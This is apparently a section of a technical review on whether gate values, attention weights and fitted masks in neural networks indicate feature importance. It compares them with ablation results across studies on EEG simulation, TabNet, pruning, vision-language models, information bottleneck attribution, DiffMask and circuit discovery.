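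The counterpart of their uniform-weights test for gates is Huang and colleagues' training with constant gates. Those gates kept most of the improvement, so differences in gates between photos cannot account for much of the benefit in that experiment and are unlikely to explain individual answers well. The mixing problem applies to gates too, because a channel deep in an image network combines evidence from many earlier channels and a large part of the picture.

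### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments change a trained model and compare the result with its attention weights. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studies a detector of fake voices in which six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements attend to 13 layers of a large speech network. People could read the attention weights as showing which layers matter. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and measured how much the error rate rose.

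For replayed recordings of real voices, removing a layer tended to do more harm when the layer had more attention (a rank correlation of +0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is not evidence of a relation in either direction. The attention map barely changed when Won resampled the test recordings, so a map's stability doesn't establish that it is faithful.

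Removing the hand-designed measurements raised the error on replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Attention was therefore informative on replayed recordings, where the detector benefited from the branch that produces it. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about tasks that do not need attention. The test is small, with 13 layers and one trained network. Won applies the lesson to gates as well, and criticises an earlier study that took learned gating weights to show that one group of features supplies about 20% of a detector's combined representation.

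In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights of language models to see whether the models' behaviour would change too. They suspected that function words such as "of" and punctuation such as commas help a model retain earlier context. They added a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax, which raised the attention to them by 16% to 24%.

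This made no significant difference in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, though in only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. However, inserting commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive.

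The experiment is better evidence against their particular hypothesis than against attention weights in general. They applied the same push in every layer and head of models trained without it, so the objection that attention weights are not free-standing numbers applies here too. They also confirmed the extra attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results are for longer distances.

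The way researchers remove tokens can determine whether attention qualifies as an explanation. In *ICE* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attention and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts. They then count how often the kept tokens preserve the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A result of 50% means the explanation is no better than chance.

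For a Llama-3.2 model on a task about how two sentences relate, attention beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two methods gave nearly the same figures (77.3% and 77.5%). Changing the method moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across a 55% threshold. On long film reviews, replacement mostly gave higher figures than deletion, so it was not always the stricter test.

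In 18 of the 56 deletion tests in these experiments, the explanation did worse than random tokens, and most of these explanations were based on gradients. Low agreement with gradients, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison, is therefore not enough to show that attention is unfaithful. Basu and Chakraborty also found almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched the words people marked as reasons.

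If an explanation can be faithful for one kind of change but not another, a definition of faithfulness has to specify the change. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the explanation to predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and requires training to have prepared the model for those changes.

Input-dependent gates meet the second condition more easily than words do. Such a gate takes many different values during training, so resetting it to another value in its usual range keeps the network fairly close to its training conditions, though the combination with the other gates may be new. Setting the gate to exactly 0 may be as far from those conditions as a sentence with most of its words missing. To meet the first condition, the gate values would have to predict how much the output changes when we reset them.

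## Gate values tested by removing features

If a gate value shows how important a feature is, removing a feature with a high gate should reduce performance more than removing one with a low gate. Researchers can remove a feature from a trained network and leave everything else as it is, which measures how much that network relies on the feature. They can also train a new network without the feature to measure how well a network can learn the task without it. Both procedures are usually called ablation.

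### Seven features of simulated brain signals

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared gates with ablation directly in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers simulated such recordings with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for interacting groups of neurons. They trained networks to infer four of the model's settings from a recording, such as how strongly the neurons are connected and how much input they receive. Because they had generated the recordings, they knew the true value of each setting.

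The networks receive seven summary features for each of five electrodes, not the raw signal. The features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small gating network averages them over the electrodes and computes one gate for each of the seven, using a sigmoid in one version and softmax in another. The gating network trains together with the rest of the network, and the training objective has no term for the gates.

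To measure each feature's importance, Deshmukh and colleagues left out that feature alone, retrained the network from scratch and recorded the drop in R². This accuracy measure is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. They scored each feature's gate by the average of g × |z|, where g is the gate value and z is the standardised feature. The table shows averages over nine training runs with different random seeds.

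| Feature | Drop in R² when removed | Sigmoid score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis (weight of extreme values) | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness (asymmetry) | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity (irregularity) | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility (average speed of oscillation) | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
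| Spectral slope (how power falls with frequency) | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

Removing total signal power did five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet this feature had the lowest sigmoid score and the second-lowest softmax score. The rank correlation between gate scores and the damage from removing each feature was −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates, and it was negative in all nine runs. The two kinds of gate agreed fairly well (0.64), so the gates were not simply random.

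The result does not depend on one feature. Without total signal power, both correlations were −0.41. With dominant frequency also removed, they were −0.30 and −0.33. The exact figures deserve less weight than their sign, because there are only seven features and three of them have almost the same drop in R².

The networks with sigmoid gates were as accurate as those without gates (an R² of 0.792 against 0.791), so poor training does not explain the disagreement. Softmax gates lowered R² to 0.761. This loss is about as large as the one from removing Hjorth mobility, though Deshmukh and colleagues consider it small.

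Part of the disagreement comes from scoring the gates by g × |z|. With the raw gate values, the correlations were still negative but much weaker, at −0.30 for sigmoid and −0.21 for softmax. Standardising gives every feature the same standard deviation, but not the same average |z|. A feature that is always 1 or −1 has an average |z| of 1. A feature that is 0 in 96% of recordings and 5 or −5 in the rest has the same standard deviation, but an average |z| of only 0.2. The score therefore depends partly on the shape of a feature's distribution, which has nothing to do with its importance. It also leaves out the weights that follow, as the gated activations did in the three-channel network.

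Deshmukh and colleagues do not establish what the gates reflect instead of importance, or whether the disagreement would persist with real recordings, whose true settings are unknown.

Overlap between features could explain some of the mismatch between gate values and the effects of removal. Total signal power is the only one of the seven features that changes when the whole signal gets stronger, so no other feature can replace it. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so a network that loses one can use the other. Their high gates might therefore be appropriate for frequency information as a whole, even though removing either feature alone does little harm. Training networks with both features removed would test this. Overlap would not explain the low gates on total signal power, but the sigmoid scores differ by a factor of at most 1.7, and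 later layers can easily compensate with larger weights.

### What retraining measures

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a paper on gamma-ray telescope data, distinguishes between analysing a trained model to find which features it relies on and retraining without a feature to measure how much performance would suffer if that feature were unavailable. Retraining also avoids testing a network on inputs unlike any it has seen, which can happen when researchers delete a feature from a trained network.

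Ablation with and without retraining can lead to opposite conclusions. In the three-channel network, deleting channel 3 lowers the "dog" score from 3.45 to 1.45, so this network uses it. But if channel 2 responds to the same features of the photo, a network trained without channel 3 could give channel 2 a larger weight and classify dogs just as well. Ablation with retraining would then show that channel 3 is dispensable.

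Deshmukh and colleagues call their retraining test a causal measure of each feature's contribution. It measures how much a feature adds to what a newly trained network can achieve, and that depends on what the other six features offer. They did not report setting a feature to zero in a trained gated network, so the study does not show how much each trained network relied on each feature. They trained 90 networks, nine for each of the three designs and nine for each of the seven removals. They therefore ran the removals for only one design, and at least one of the two kinds of gate was not compared with removals from its own design. The study is still good evidence that gates cannot replace a retraining test.

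Ablation without retraining can also mislead, for example when two components perform the same function. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contrasts it with activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input. Patching can change the output even when the component is not necessary, so an effect from patching does not contradict the lack of an effect from ablation.

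Removing many parts of a network at once makes it hard to tell whether those particular parts were irreplaceable or the network simply lost capacity. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed individual weights from three image networks. The largest weights mattered most individually, but groups of smaller weights also had a substantial effect together. The networks did not recover when retrained with the largest 10% of weights held at zero, and the paper notes that lost capacity may be part of the reason. Removing one of seven input features is less likely to cause this problem.

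### Masks that find known features

Some networks for tabular data compute gates specifically to select features. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) processes each row of a table in several steps. At each step, it multiplies the input features by a mask computed with sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros. The values in a mask sum to 1, and a penalty during training encourages the network to use few features at each step.

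Arık and Pfister compute one importance value per feature by averaging the masks, weighting each mask by how much its step adds to the final decision. This makes the value closer to a contribution than to a gate. Suppose the first step has a mask of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and an output of size 1, and the second has a mask of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and an output of size 3. An unweighted average gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), which ranks the first feature highest. Weighting by output size gives (0.20, 0.43, 0.38), which ranks it lowest.

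"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" tests TabNet on synthetic data whose relevant features are known. In one data set, the answer depends only on features 3 to 6. In another, it depends on either features 1 and 2 or features 3 to 6, and feature 11 determines which. The masks were close to zero for irrelevant features in both cases.

Removal tests agree with the masks here, since removing the features that TabNet masked out improved a network's predictions. On the first data set, a network with all the features had an AUC of 0.789, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that received only the relevant features reached 0.873, and TabNet reached 0.892.

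This test is easier than the EEG one because the masks only had to separate useful features from useless ones, whereas the EEG gates had to rank seven features, most of which were useful. The EEG gates did not reliably separate useful features from useless ones either. Both kinds of gate gave spectral slope higher scores than total signal power, even though removing spectral slope had no detectable effect.

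On real data, TabNet's masks are harder to interpret. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) observes that the original masks highlight several features for each row, and proposes a version with sparser masks. On synthetic data, most of the new masks highlighted the four features that determined the answer, but very sparse masks lowered accuracy, so a mask that is easy to read may come from a less accurate model. Deshmukh and colleagues also cite a comparison on US census data in which learned masks and attention scores agreed little with KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating each feature's contribution to a prediction. The comparison does not show which method was wrong.

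Forecasting models also use gates to select variables. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) predicts deaths in armed conflicts from many measurements, multiplying each by a static gain that is never negative and may exceed 1. A penalty during training pushes the gains towards zero, and the researchers treat the measurements with the largest gains as selected. A gain of exactly zero removes a measurement, but the order of the nonzero gains is less reliable because the next layer can rescale them. This is a good reason to calculate a separate ablation importance, as the researchers do by setting one gain to zero in the trained model without retraining.

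### Pruning by gate values

Pruning can test whether low gate values mark dispensable channels, because removing such channels should preserve the network's accuracy. Liu and colleagues' network slimming passed this test with static scale factors and a penalty. Yamamoto and Maeno (2018) tried it with input-dependent gates in *PCAS*.

In one pruning method, researchers froze the weights of a trained image network and inserted a small gating network before each layer to be pruned. After training the gating networks, they averaged each channel's gate over all the training images and deleted the channels with the lowest averages. They then removed the gating networks, which served only to choose channels, and trained the smaller network further.

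An ordinary sigmoid gate is poorly suited to this. The frozen network already works well without gates, so the easiest solution is to leave every gate near 1, which gives no useful ranking. Yamamoto and Maeno therefore used softmax, multiplied by

C / (1 + α(C − 1)),

where C is the number of channels and α is a setting that rises during training. At α = 0, a layer with equal softmax weights has gates of 1 and passes everything. With 64 channels and α = 0.06, the same equal weights give gates of only about 0.21. A channel can then stay fully open only if others close, so the gating network has to choose.

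Removing half of the channels from ResNet-50 this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 72.72% to 72.68%. Removing 65% lowered it to 70.25%. In a smaller test, softmax gates trained on a frozen network worked better for choosing channels than softmax gates trained together with the network or the sigmoid gates of SE blocks.

These results show that gates can provide a useful ranking, but the test is lenient because further training can repair much of the damage from removing the wrong channels. Yamamoto and Maeno removed many channels together and compared their method with other pruning methods, so the results do not show whether the channel with the tenth-highest gate matters more than the one with the twentieth-highest.

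### Removing a whole source of information

Other networks use gates to combine different kinds of input. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*, Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026) built SeRIn, a model that judges a speaker's sentiment from words, sound and video. Separate sets of internal vectors use attention to collect information from the sound and the video, and sigmoid gates scale each channel of that information.

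When the researchers removed the video from a test set of Chinese film and television clips, the gates on the video pathway closed and the gates on the audio pathway opened. The change was strongest in the earlier of the gated layers. Nobody had trained the gates to respond to missing video, so this is evidence that they can reflect whether an input is available.

According to the paper's equations, however, removing the video should not have changed the audio gates, because they depend only on vectors that receive information from the words and the sound. The software may differ from the paper's description, or the reported audio gates may include some from a pathway that combines sound and video.

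The researchers removed an input and observed the gates, whereas an importance test would use the gates to predict the effect on the answer. A gate could close when the video is missing even if the model hardly uses video when it is present. Removing the gates on these attention pathways lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points on each of two data sets (84.30% to 83.98%, and 87.79% to 87.50%). Filippakopoulos and colleagues leave conflicting sources, such as friendly words in an angry voice, for later work. Such conflicts would better test whether the gates select between sources.

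### Signals that receive attention but have no effect

Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, compared gate values with ablation results in models that answer questions about images. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5, they froze the original weights and added a pathway carrying information about how image regions relate to each other, such as which region contains another. Small trainable additions let the model adapt. The pathway either adjusts the attention between parts of the image or inserts four extra vectors into the model's input. A single learned number, the same for every image, scales the new signal. The researchers call this number a gate, although it can be negative when it scales the extra vectors.

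They report that the gate closed in all five designs they tried on LLaVA-1.5 and in all 18 runs on two other models. They then measured accuracy on questions about relations between objects, with the signal at its learned strength and with it set to zero.

| Pathway in LLaVA-1.5 | Learned multiplier | Accuracy with signal at zero (%) | Accuracy at learned strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjusted attention | 0.44 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
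| extra vectors, scaled to the length of text vectors | −0.36 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| extra vectors at their original length | 0.005 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

The third signal had the smallest multiplier, 0.005, but by far the largest effect. It lowered accuracy on these questions by 6.7 percentage points, so the model was using it. On a different test, where the model chooses between two captions, the same signal raised accuracy by 1.5 points. The signal with a multiplier of 0.44 made no difference to accuracy, and even tripling it changed almost nothing.

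Normalisation explains much of this. The model rescales each vector to a standard length before computing with it, which largely undoes the gate's scaling. The researchers calculate that multipliers above about 0.003 already bring the extra vectors close to full size after this step. Normalisation keeps a vector's direction, so the sign of the multiplier still matters. At −0.005, accuracy rose to 53.5%. A scale factor placed before batch normalisation loses its effect in the same way.

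Attention weights were no better as a guide to how much the features affected accuracy. In another model with rescaled vectors, the four extra positions received 26.1% of the attention from the positions where the model writes its answer, about 40 times their share if attention were spread evenly. When the researchers replaced the four vectors with zeros, the positions still received 24.5%, and accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. When they let the signal through at full strength, the share fell to 1.4%. The positions act as attention sinks and receive the most attention when they contain little or nothing.

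The result of an ablation also depends on whether the four extra positions are filled with zeros or removed. In the model with the multiplier of 0.005, accuracy was 50.7% with zeros but 54.3% when the researchers removed the positions. Comparing the intact model with the zeroed version shows whether it uses the signal, while a comparison with no extra positions shows whether the pathway improves accuracy.

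Farazi and colleagues recommend using ablation, rather than gate or attention values, to test whether a model uses a signal. They limit their claims to signals that depend only on the image and are controlled by a single learned number. They also trained most of their LLaVA designs only once. Gates that respond to the question may not close in the same way, but the 0.005 multiplier shows that a model can still use a signal whose gate is nearly closed.

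### Gates presented as confidence or importance

Some recent papers interpret gate values without this kind of test. In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) give a language model access to the grammatical structure of its input through an extra attention pathway. Each attention head has a sigmoid gate at each token, and they interpret the gate's value as the model's confidence in using the grammatical information.

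Removing the gates from the design lowered accuracy on a grammar benchmark from 83.12% to 81.68%, and on MMLU from 71.02% to 69.80%. This shows that the gates help, but not that a gate value of 0.9 indicates more confidence than a value of 0.3.

Another experiment casts doubt on the interpretation that gate values measure confidence in the grammatical information. If they did, the gates should close when that information is nonsense, and accuracy should return to roughly the 80.87% of a comparable model without the pathway. Instead, accuracy on the grammar benchmark was 74.36% with random grammatical structures and 60.55% with scrambled ones. The gates evidently let through enough bad information to lower accuracy considerably. This is less surprising because each gate depends on the token's own vector and not directly on the grammatical structure whose reliability it is supposed to reflect.

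In *Multimodal Chip Physical Design Engineer Assistant*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) predict where the wiring on a computer chip will be too crowded. Their model assigns a gating value to each of 25 layout features, such as how tightly the connection points cluster, and they interpret each value as the feature's importance. Because the values can be negative, they are gains rather than gates.

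They checked whether the signs of the gating values matched the direction of differences in crowding between pairs of designs, and asked experienced chip designers to review selected cases. Agreement on these points makes the values plausible, but a feature can correlate with crowding without influencing the model's prediction. They also changed a design according to the model's suggestions and found less crowding afterwards. This supports the suggestions as a whole, but six features changed together, so it does not show whether the gating values ranked them correctly. Removing each feature separately would test this more directly.

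### When gates have agreed with removal

Designs that discourage open gates show the clearest agreement between gate values and the effects of removing features. TabNet and network slimming use a penalty, and Yamamoto and Maeno make the channels compete. The sigmoid gates in the EEG study had neither, so closing the gate on a useless feature brought no benefit.

Competition between gates is not enough to make their values match ablation results, since the softmax gates in the EEG study did not match either. The rest of that network trained together with the gates and could compensate for low values. Yamamoto and Maeno prevented this by freezing the other weights, and their softmax gates gave a worse ranking when those weights were not frozen. Network slimming limits compensation by penalising large weights. TabNet trains everything together, but its masks can reach exactly zero, and no later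 weight can restore a feature multiplied by zero.

The successful tests were also coarser than the EEG study. They identified features or channels that a network could do without, usually as a group and after further training. None of them showed that a feature with a gate of 0.6 is more important than one with a gate of 0.4, or that the gates for one photograph explain the network's answer for that photograph.

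Gates are attractive as a measure of importance because reading them takes almost no computation, while ablation with retraining requires a new network for every feature. Retraining is infeasible for a large model with thousands of channels, but may be quite quick for a small one. At the average time per run that Deshmukh and colleagues report, their 63 networks with a feature removed took about three and a half hours on a laptop.

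## Masks fitted to explain a trained network

Ordinary training sets a network's own gates to serve the task, and ranking feature maps by gate value often disagrees with the results of removing them. Researchers can instead freeze a trained network, add new multipliers between 0 and 1, and adjust only those. These multipliers, called a fitted mask, serve only to show what the network needs for its answer. Researchers adjust them to preserve the answer while letting through as little as possible.

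Suppose the three-channel network outputs "dog" whenever the score is above 2.4. The channels contribute 0.45, 1.00 and 2.00, so no single channel is enough. A mask of (0, 1, 1) on the gated activations drops channel 1, which has the highest gate, but the score is still 3.00, so the answer stays the same.

As in Yamamoto and Maeno's pruning method, freezing the weights keeps the rest of the network from compensating. The mask values also have a stated purpose, but they describe a network that researchers have modified. A mask value of 0.2 scales its channel only in the experiment, unlike a gate of 0.2 for a photo, which scales its channel whenever the network processes that photo.

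### Information bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, block features with noise instead of multiplying them by zero. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, takes five steps to explain the classification of one photo. A "unit" here is one channel at one position.

1. They run the frozen network on many images to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's activation R.
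2. They insert a layer partway through the network that replaces R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as R. At λ = 1 the unit is unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through.
3. They compute each λ as the sigmoid of a free number α and start all of these at 5, so λ ≈ 0.993 and the network behaves almost as before.
4. They adjust the α values in ten steps to lower L = L_CE + βL_I. L_CE is the classification error for the target class, L_I is the amount of information that gets through, and β sets the balance between them. Each step uses ten copies of the photo with different noise, which makes 100 passes through the network.
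5. They add up the information over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the photo. This gives a heatmap in bits.

Matching the noise to each unit keeps the input to later layers near its usual range. The mask discards everything if β is too large and lets through more information than the classification needs if β is too small. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask slightly, because some layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the heatmap. A faster version trains a second network to predict the mask from the feature maps, so there is no need to fit a mask for each new photo.

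### What a mask value costs

The information cost compares the distribution of Z with that of pure noise. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it equals

ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / (2s₂²) − 1/2.

For a given photo, R is fixed and only the noise varies. Z therefore has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, while pure noise has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let d = (R − μ)/σ be the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations. The two means then differ by λdσ. When we put these values into the formula, σ cancels:

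cost = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²d² − 1] / 2.

The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits.

| Mask value λ | Cost at d = 0 (bits) | Cost at d = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

A mask value λ of 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.46 bits for a unit with an average activation and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away, so a plot of the raw λ values would be misleading. Even an average activation carries a penalty, because Z then varies less than pure noise. The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

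The rescaling that makes the size of a gate partly arbitrary does not affect this measure. If we multiply a feature map by 4 and divide the weights after it by 4, then R, μ and σ are all multiplied by 4 and d stays the same. The same λ therefore gives the same value of the measure and has the same effect on the output.

### What zero bits guarantees

The estimated information, averaged over images, is never less than the information Z actually carries about R. Schulz and colleagues treat the units as independent and normally distributed, and any error in this assumption can only raise the estimate. If the estimate for a region is zero bits and the network still predicts the right class, it can do without information from that region.

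Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use the region when it processes the original photo without noise. High-scoring regions may not be necessary. In a photo of two dogs, the mask might discard one of them because the other is enough.

The guarantee is also weaker for units near zero than for units at zero. In ResNet-50 the masked layer has 512 maps of 28 by 28 responses, or about 400,000 units. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, yet units that cost only 0.0001 bits each could add up to 40. (The true total may be lower, because neighbouring units carry overlapping information.)

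### How the heatmaps performed

Schulz and colleagues tested the heatmaps in several ways. In one, they replaced tiles of 8 by 8 pixels with a constant, starting with either the highest-ranked tiles or the lowest. If the ranking is good, the class probability falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. In another, they measured the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object.

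| Method | Tile score, ResNet-50 | Tile score, VGG-16 | Share in box, ResNet-50 | Share in box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random ranking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| mask fitted to each photo | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| mask predicted by a second network | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

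(Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM are older methods based on gradients.)

The fitted mask has the best scores here, but its lead over Guided Grad-CAM in the tile test is small. Schulz and colleagues also chose their method's settings to do well on the tile test, while the other methods used the settings their inventors had suggested. The lead in the box test is much larger, but that test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. For example, Schulz and colleagues note that a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks. A faithful heatmap of that network would highlight the tracks and score badly on the box test.

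### Hard concrete gates

The noise method gives every unit a partial value. To find a short list of necessary parts, researchers want masks with exact zeros, but a mask of zeros and ones has no slope for training to follow. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solve this with the hard concrete gate, which is random during training:

s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a) / b),

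z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, a is a learned number that sets whether the gate tends to open or close, and b controls how often the gate takes intermediate values. The first line gives a value strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

For example, take a = 0 and b = 0.5. If u = 0.1, then s is 0.012, the stretched value is −0.085 and the gate is exactly 0. If u = 0.3, the gate is 0.086, and if u = 0.9, it is exactly 1. The gate is 0 in 23% of draws, 1 in another 23%, and in between in the rest, which provide a slope for training.

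The penalty is the probability that the gate is not zero, σ(a + b ln 11), which is 0.77 in the example. It changes smoothly with a, so training can lower it. The penalty is the same whether an open gate's value is 0.4 or 1, so it does not push useful gates towards small values, whereas a penalty on gate size would.

Louizos and colleagues trained these gates together with the network's weights to make the network smaller, and *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) still uses them this way. Other researchers have adapted them to networks whose weights are fixed.

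### DiffMask and hindsight bias

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use hard concrete gates to find the words a trained language model needs. They first describe a problem with searching for the smallest sufficient input. They trained a small network to decide whether a list contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. If the list has more 8s, the smallest input that preserves the answer is a single 8. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must take all the 8s and 1s into account. They call this problem hindsight bias, because the search shows which inputs could be removed once we know the answer.

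Their method, DiffMask, works as follows.

1. It runs the model on a text and records the vectors at each layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, a small classifier uses these vectors to vote on whether to keep each token. A token stays only if every vote is to keep it.
3. It replaces each dropped token's input vector with a learned baseline vector: x̂ = zx + (1 − z)b, where z is the token's mask value and b is the baseline.
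4. It runs the model again on the masked text and compares the two outputs.

Training adjusts the classifiers and the baseline to keep as few tokens as possible while the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The whole data set shares the same classifiers, so training cannot fit a separate solution to each text.

On the digit task, a classifier that had only the input vectors kept every digit in the list. One that also had the next layer's vectors kept just the 8s and 1s. This fits the network's design, in which that layer combines each digit with the question. De Cao and colleagues worked out which of the network's internal vectors should count by studying how it separates relevant from irrelevant digits. The distance between each method's attributions and this standard was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.18 for Schulz and colleagues' method and 0.27 for exact search.

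In a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, masking 46.3% of the input tokens barely changed the F1 score (37.9% to 38.3%). Across five training runs, the standard deviation of the token scores was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

DiffMask probably protects less well against hindsight bias at deeper layers, because a model's late layers already contain its answer. A classifier that reads them can keep only the tokens that support that answer. In a question-answering model, DiffMask dropped over 95% of tokens at the highest layers while usually preserving the prediction. De Cao and colleagues raise a similar objection to Schulz and colleagues' mask-predicting network, which uses layers that come after the masked one.

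### Finding sub-networks

Researchers also fit masks over a model's internal parts to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is sufficient for one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. They had forced most of the models' weights to be zero, so that each part had few connections.

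For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues froze the model and learned one number per neuron or channel. A positive number keeps the part, and a negative one replaces its activation with its average over the training text. The gate is therefore a step function, which has no useful slope for fitting, so they used the slope of a sigmoid instead. The objective combines the error on the task with the number of parts kept. They also tried hard concrete gates but could not get better results with them.

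One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer computes whether a token is a quotation mark and, if so, which kind. A later attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

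The best evidence comes from a task in which the model closes nested lists. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The complete model made this mistake without any mask. A correct prediction about new inputs to the unmodified network is stronger support than the mask's fit. However, the researchers spent about a day manually analyzing each of the three circuits they studied closely.

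*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fits a similar mask to attention heads. Each candidate head gets a score between 0 and 1 from a sigmoid. The k heads with the highest scores stay on, and the others are off. Apart from determining this selection, the scores affect only the gradients used in fitting. With k = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the mask is (1, 1, 0), so the second head is on and the third is off even though their scores are close. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a head is half as important as one that is fully on.

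*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes masks over individual weights and the connections between components in speech models. The objective has three parts: the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, the rest of the model should do badly without it, and the circuit should be small.

### A mask can contain the answer

The choice of what a mask keeps can itself carry information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows this with methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few pixels of each image, and a predictor must classify the image from those pixels alone.

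If the images show cats and dogs, the selector could keep the top left pixel of every cat and the top right pixel of every dog. The predictor would then learn that "top left" means cat, and the two networks would classify perfectly even though neither pixel shows any part of the animal. Jethani and colleagues prove that one pixel per image is enough to classify perfectly in this way whenever the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

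This also happens in practice. A method called L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy using a single pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues then evaluated the same selections with a separate predictor that had been trained on randomly masked images and could not have learned the code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with the separate predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|
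| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the pixels L2X selected carried almost no information of their own. Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on random masks, so it can't learn to infer the label from which pixels the selector chose.

A related failure affects features that determine which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test that determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's survival. A selector can leave out the blood test because choosing the scan or the X-ray already reveals the test's result. In simulated data with such a feature, the older methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

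Freezing the network is useful because a frozen network cannot learn a code, but a mask fitted to a chosen class can still push the network towards that class. Without a mask, the three-channel network's scores are 3.45 for "dog" and 2.6 for "cat", so its output is "dog". A mask of (1, 1, 0) changes the scores to 1.45 for "dog" and 2.8 for "cat", so the output becomes "cat". Someone who fitted the mask with "cat" as the target might present channels 1 and 2 as the explanation for a "cat" output, even though the network's output without the mask is "dog".

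Schulz and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly without a mask and 98.4% with a mask fitted to each image. They explain that the masks remove evidence against the correct class. Since the masks corrected most of the network's mistakes, they cannot explain why the network gave its original answers for those images. The information measured in bits does not include what the choice of mask contributes.

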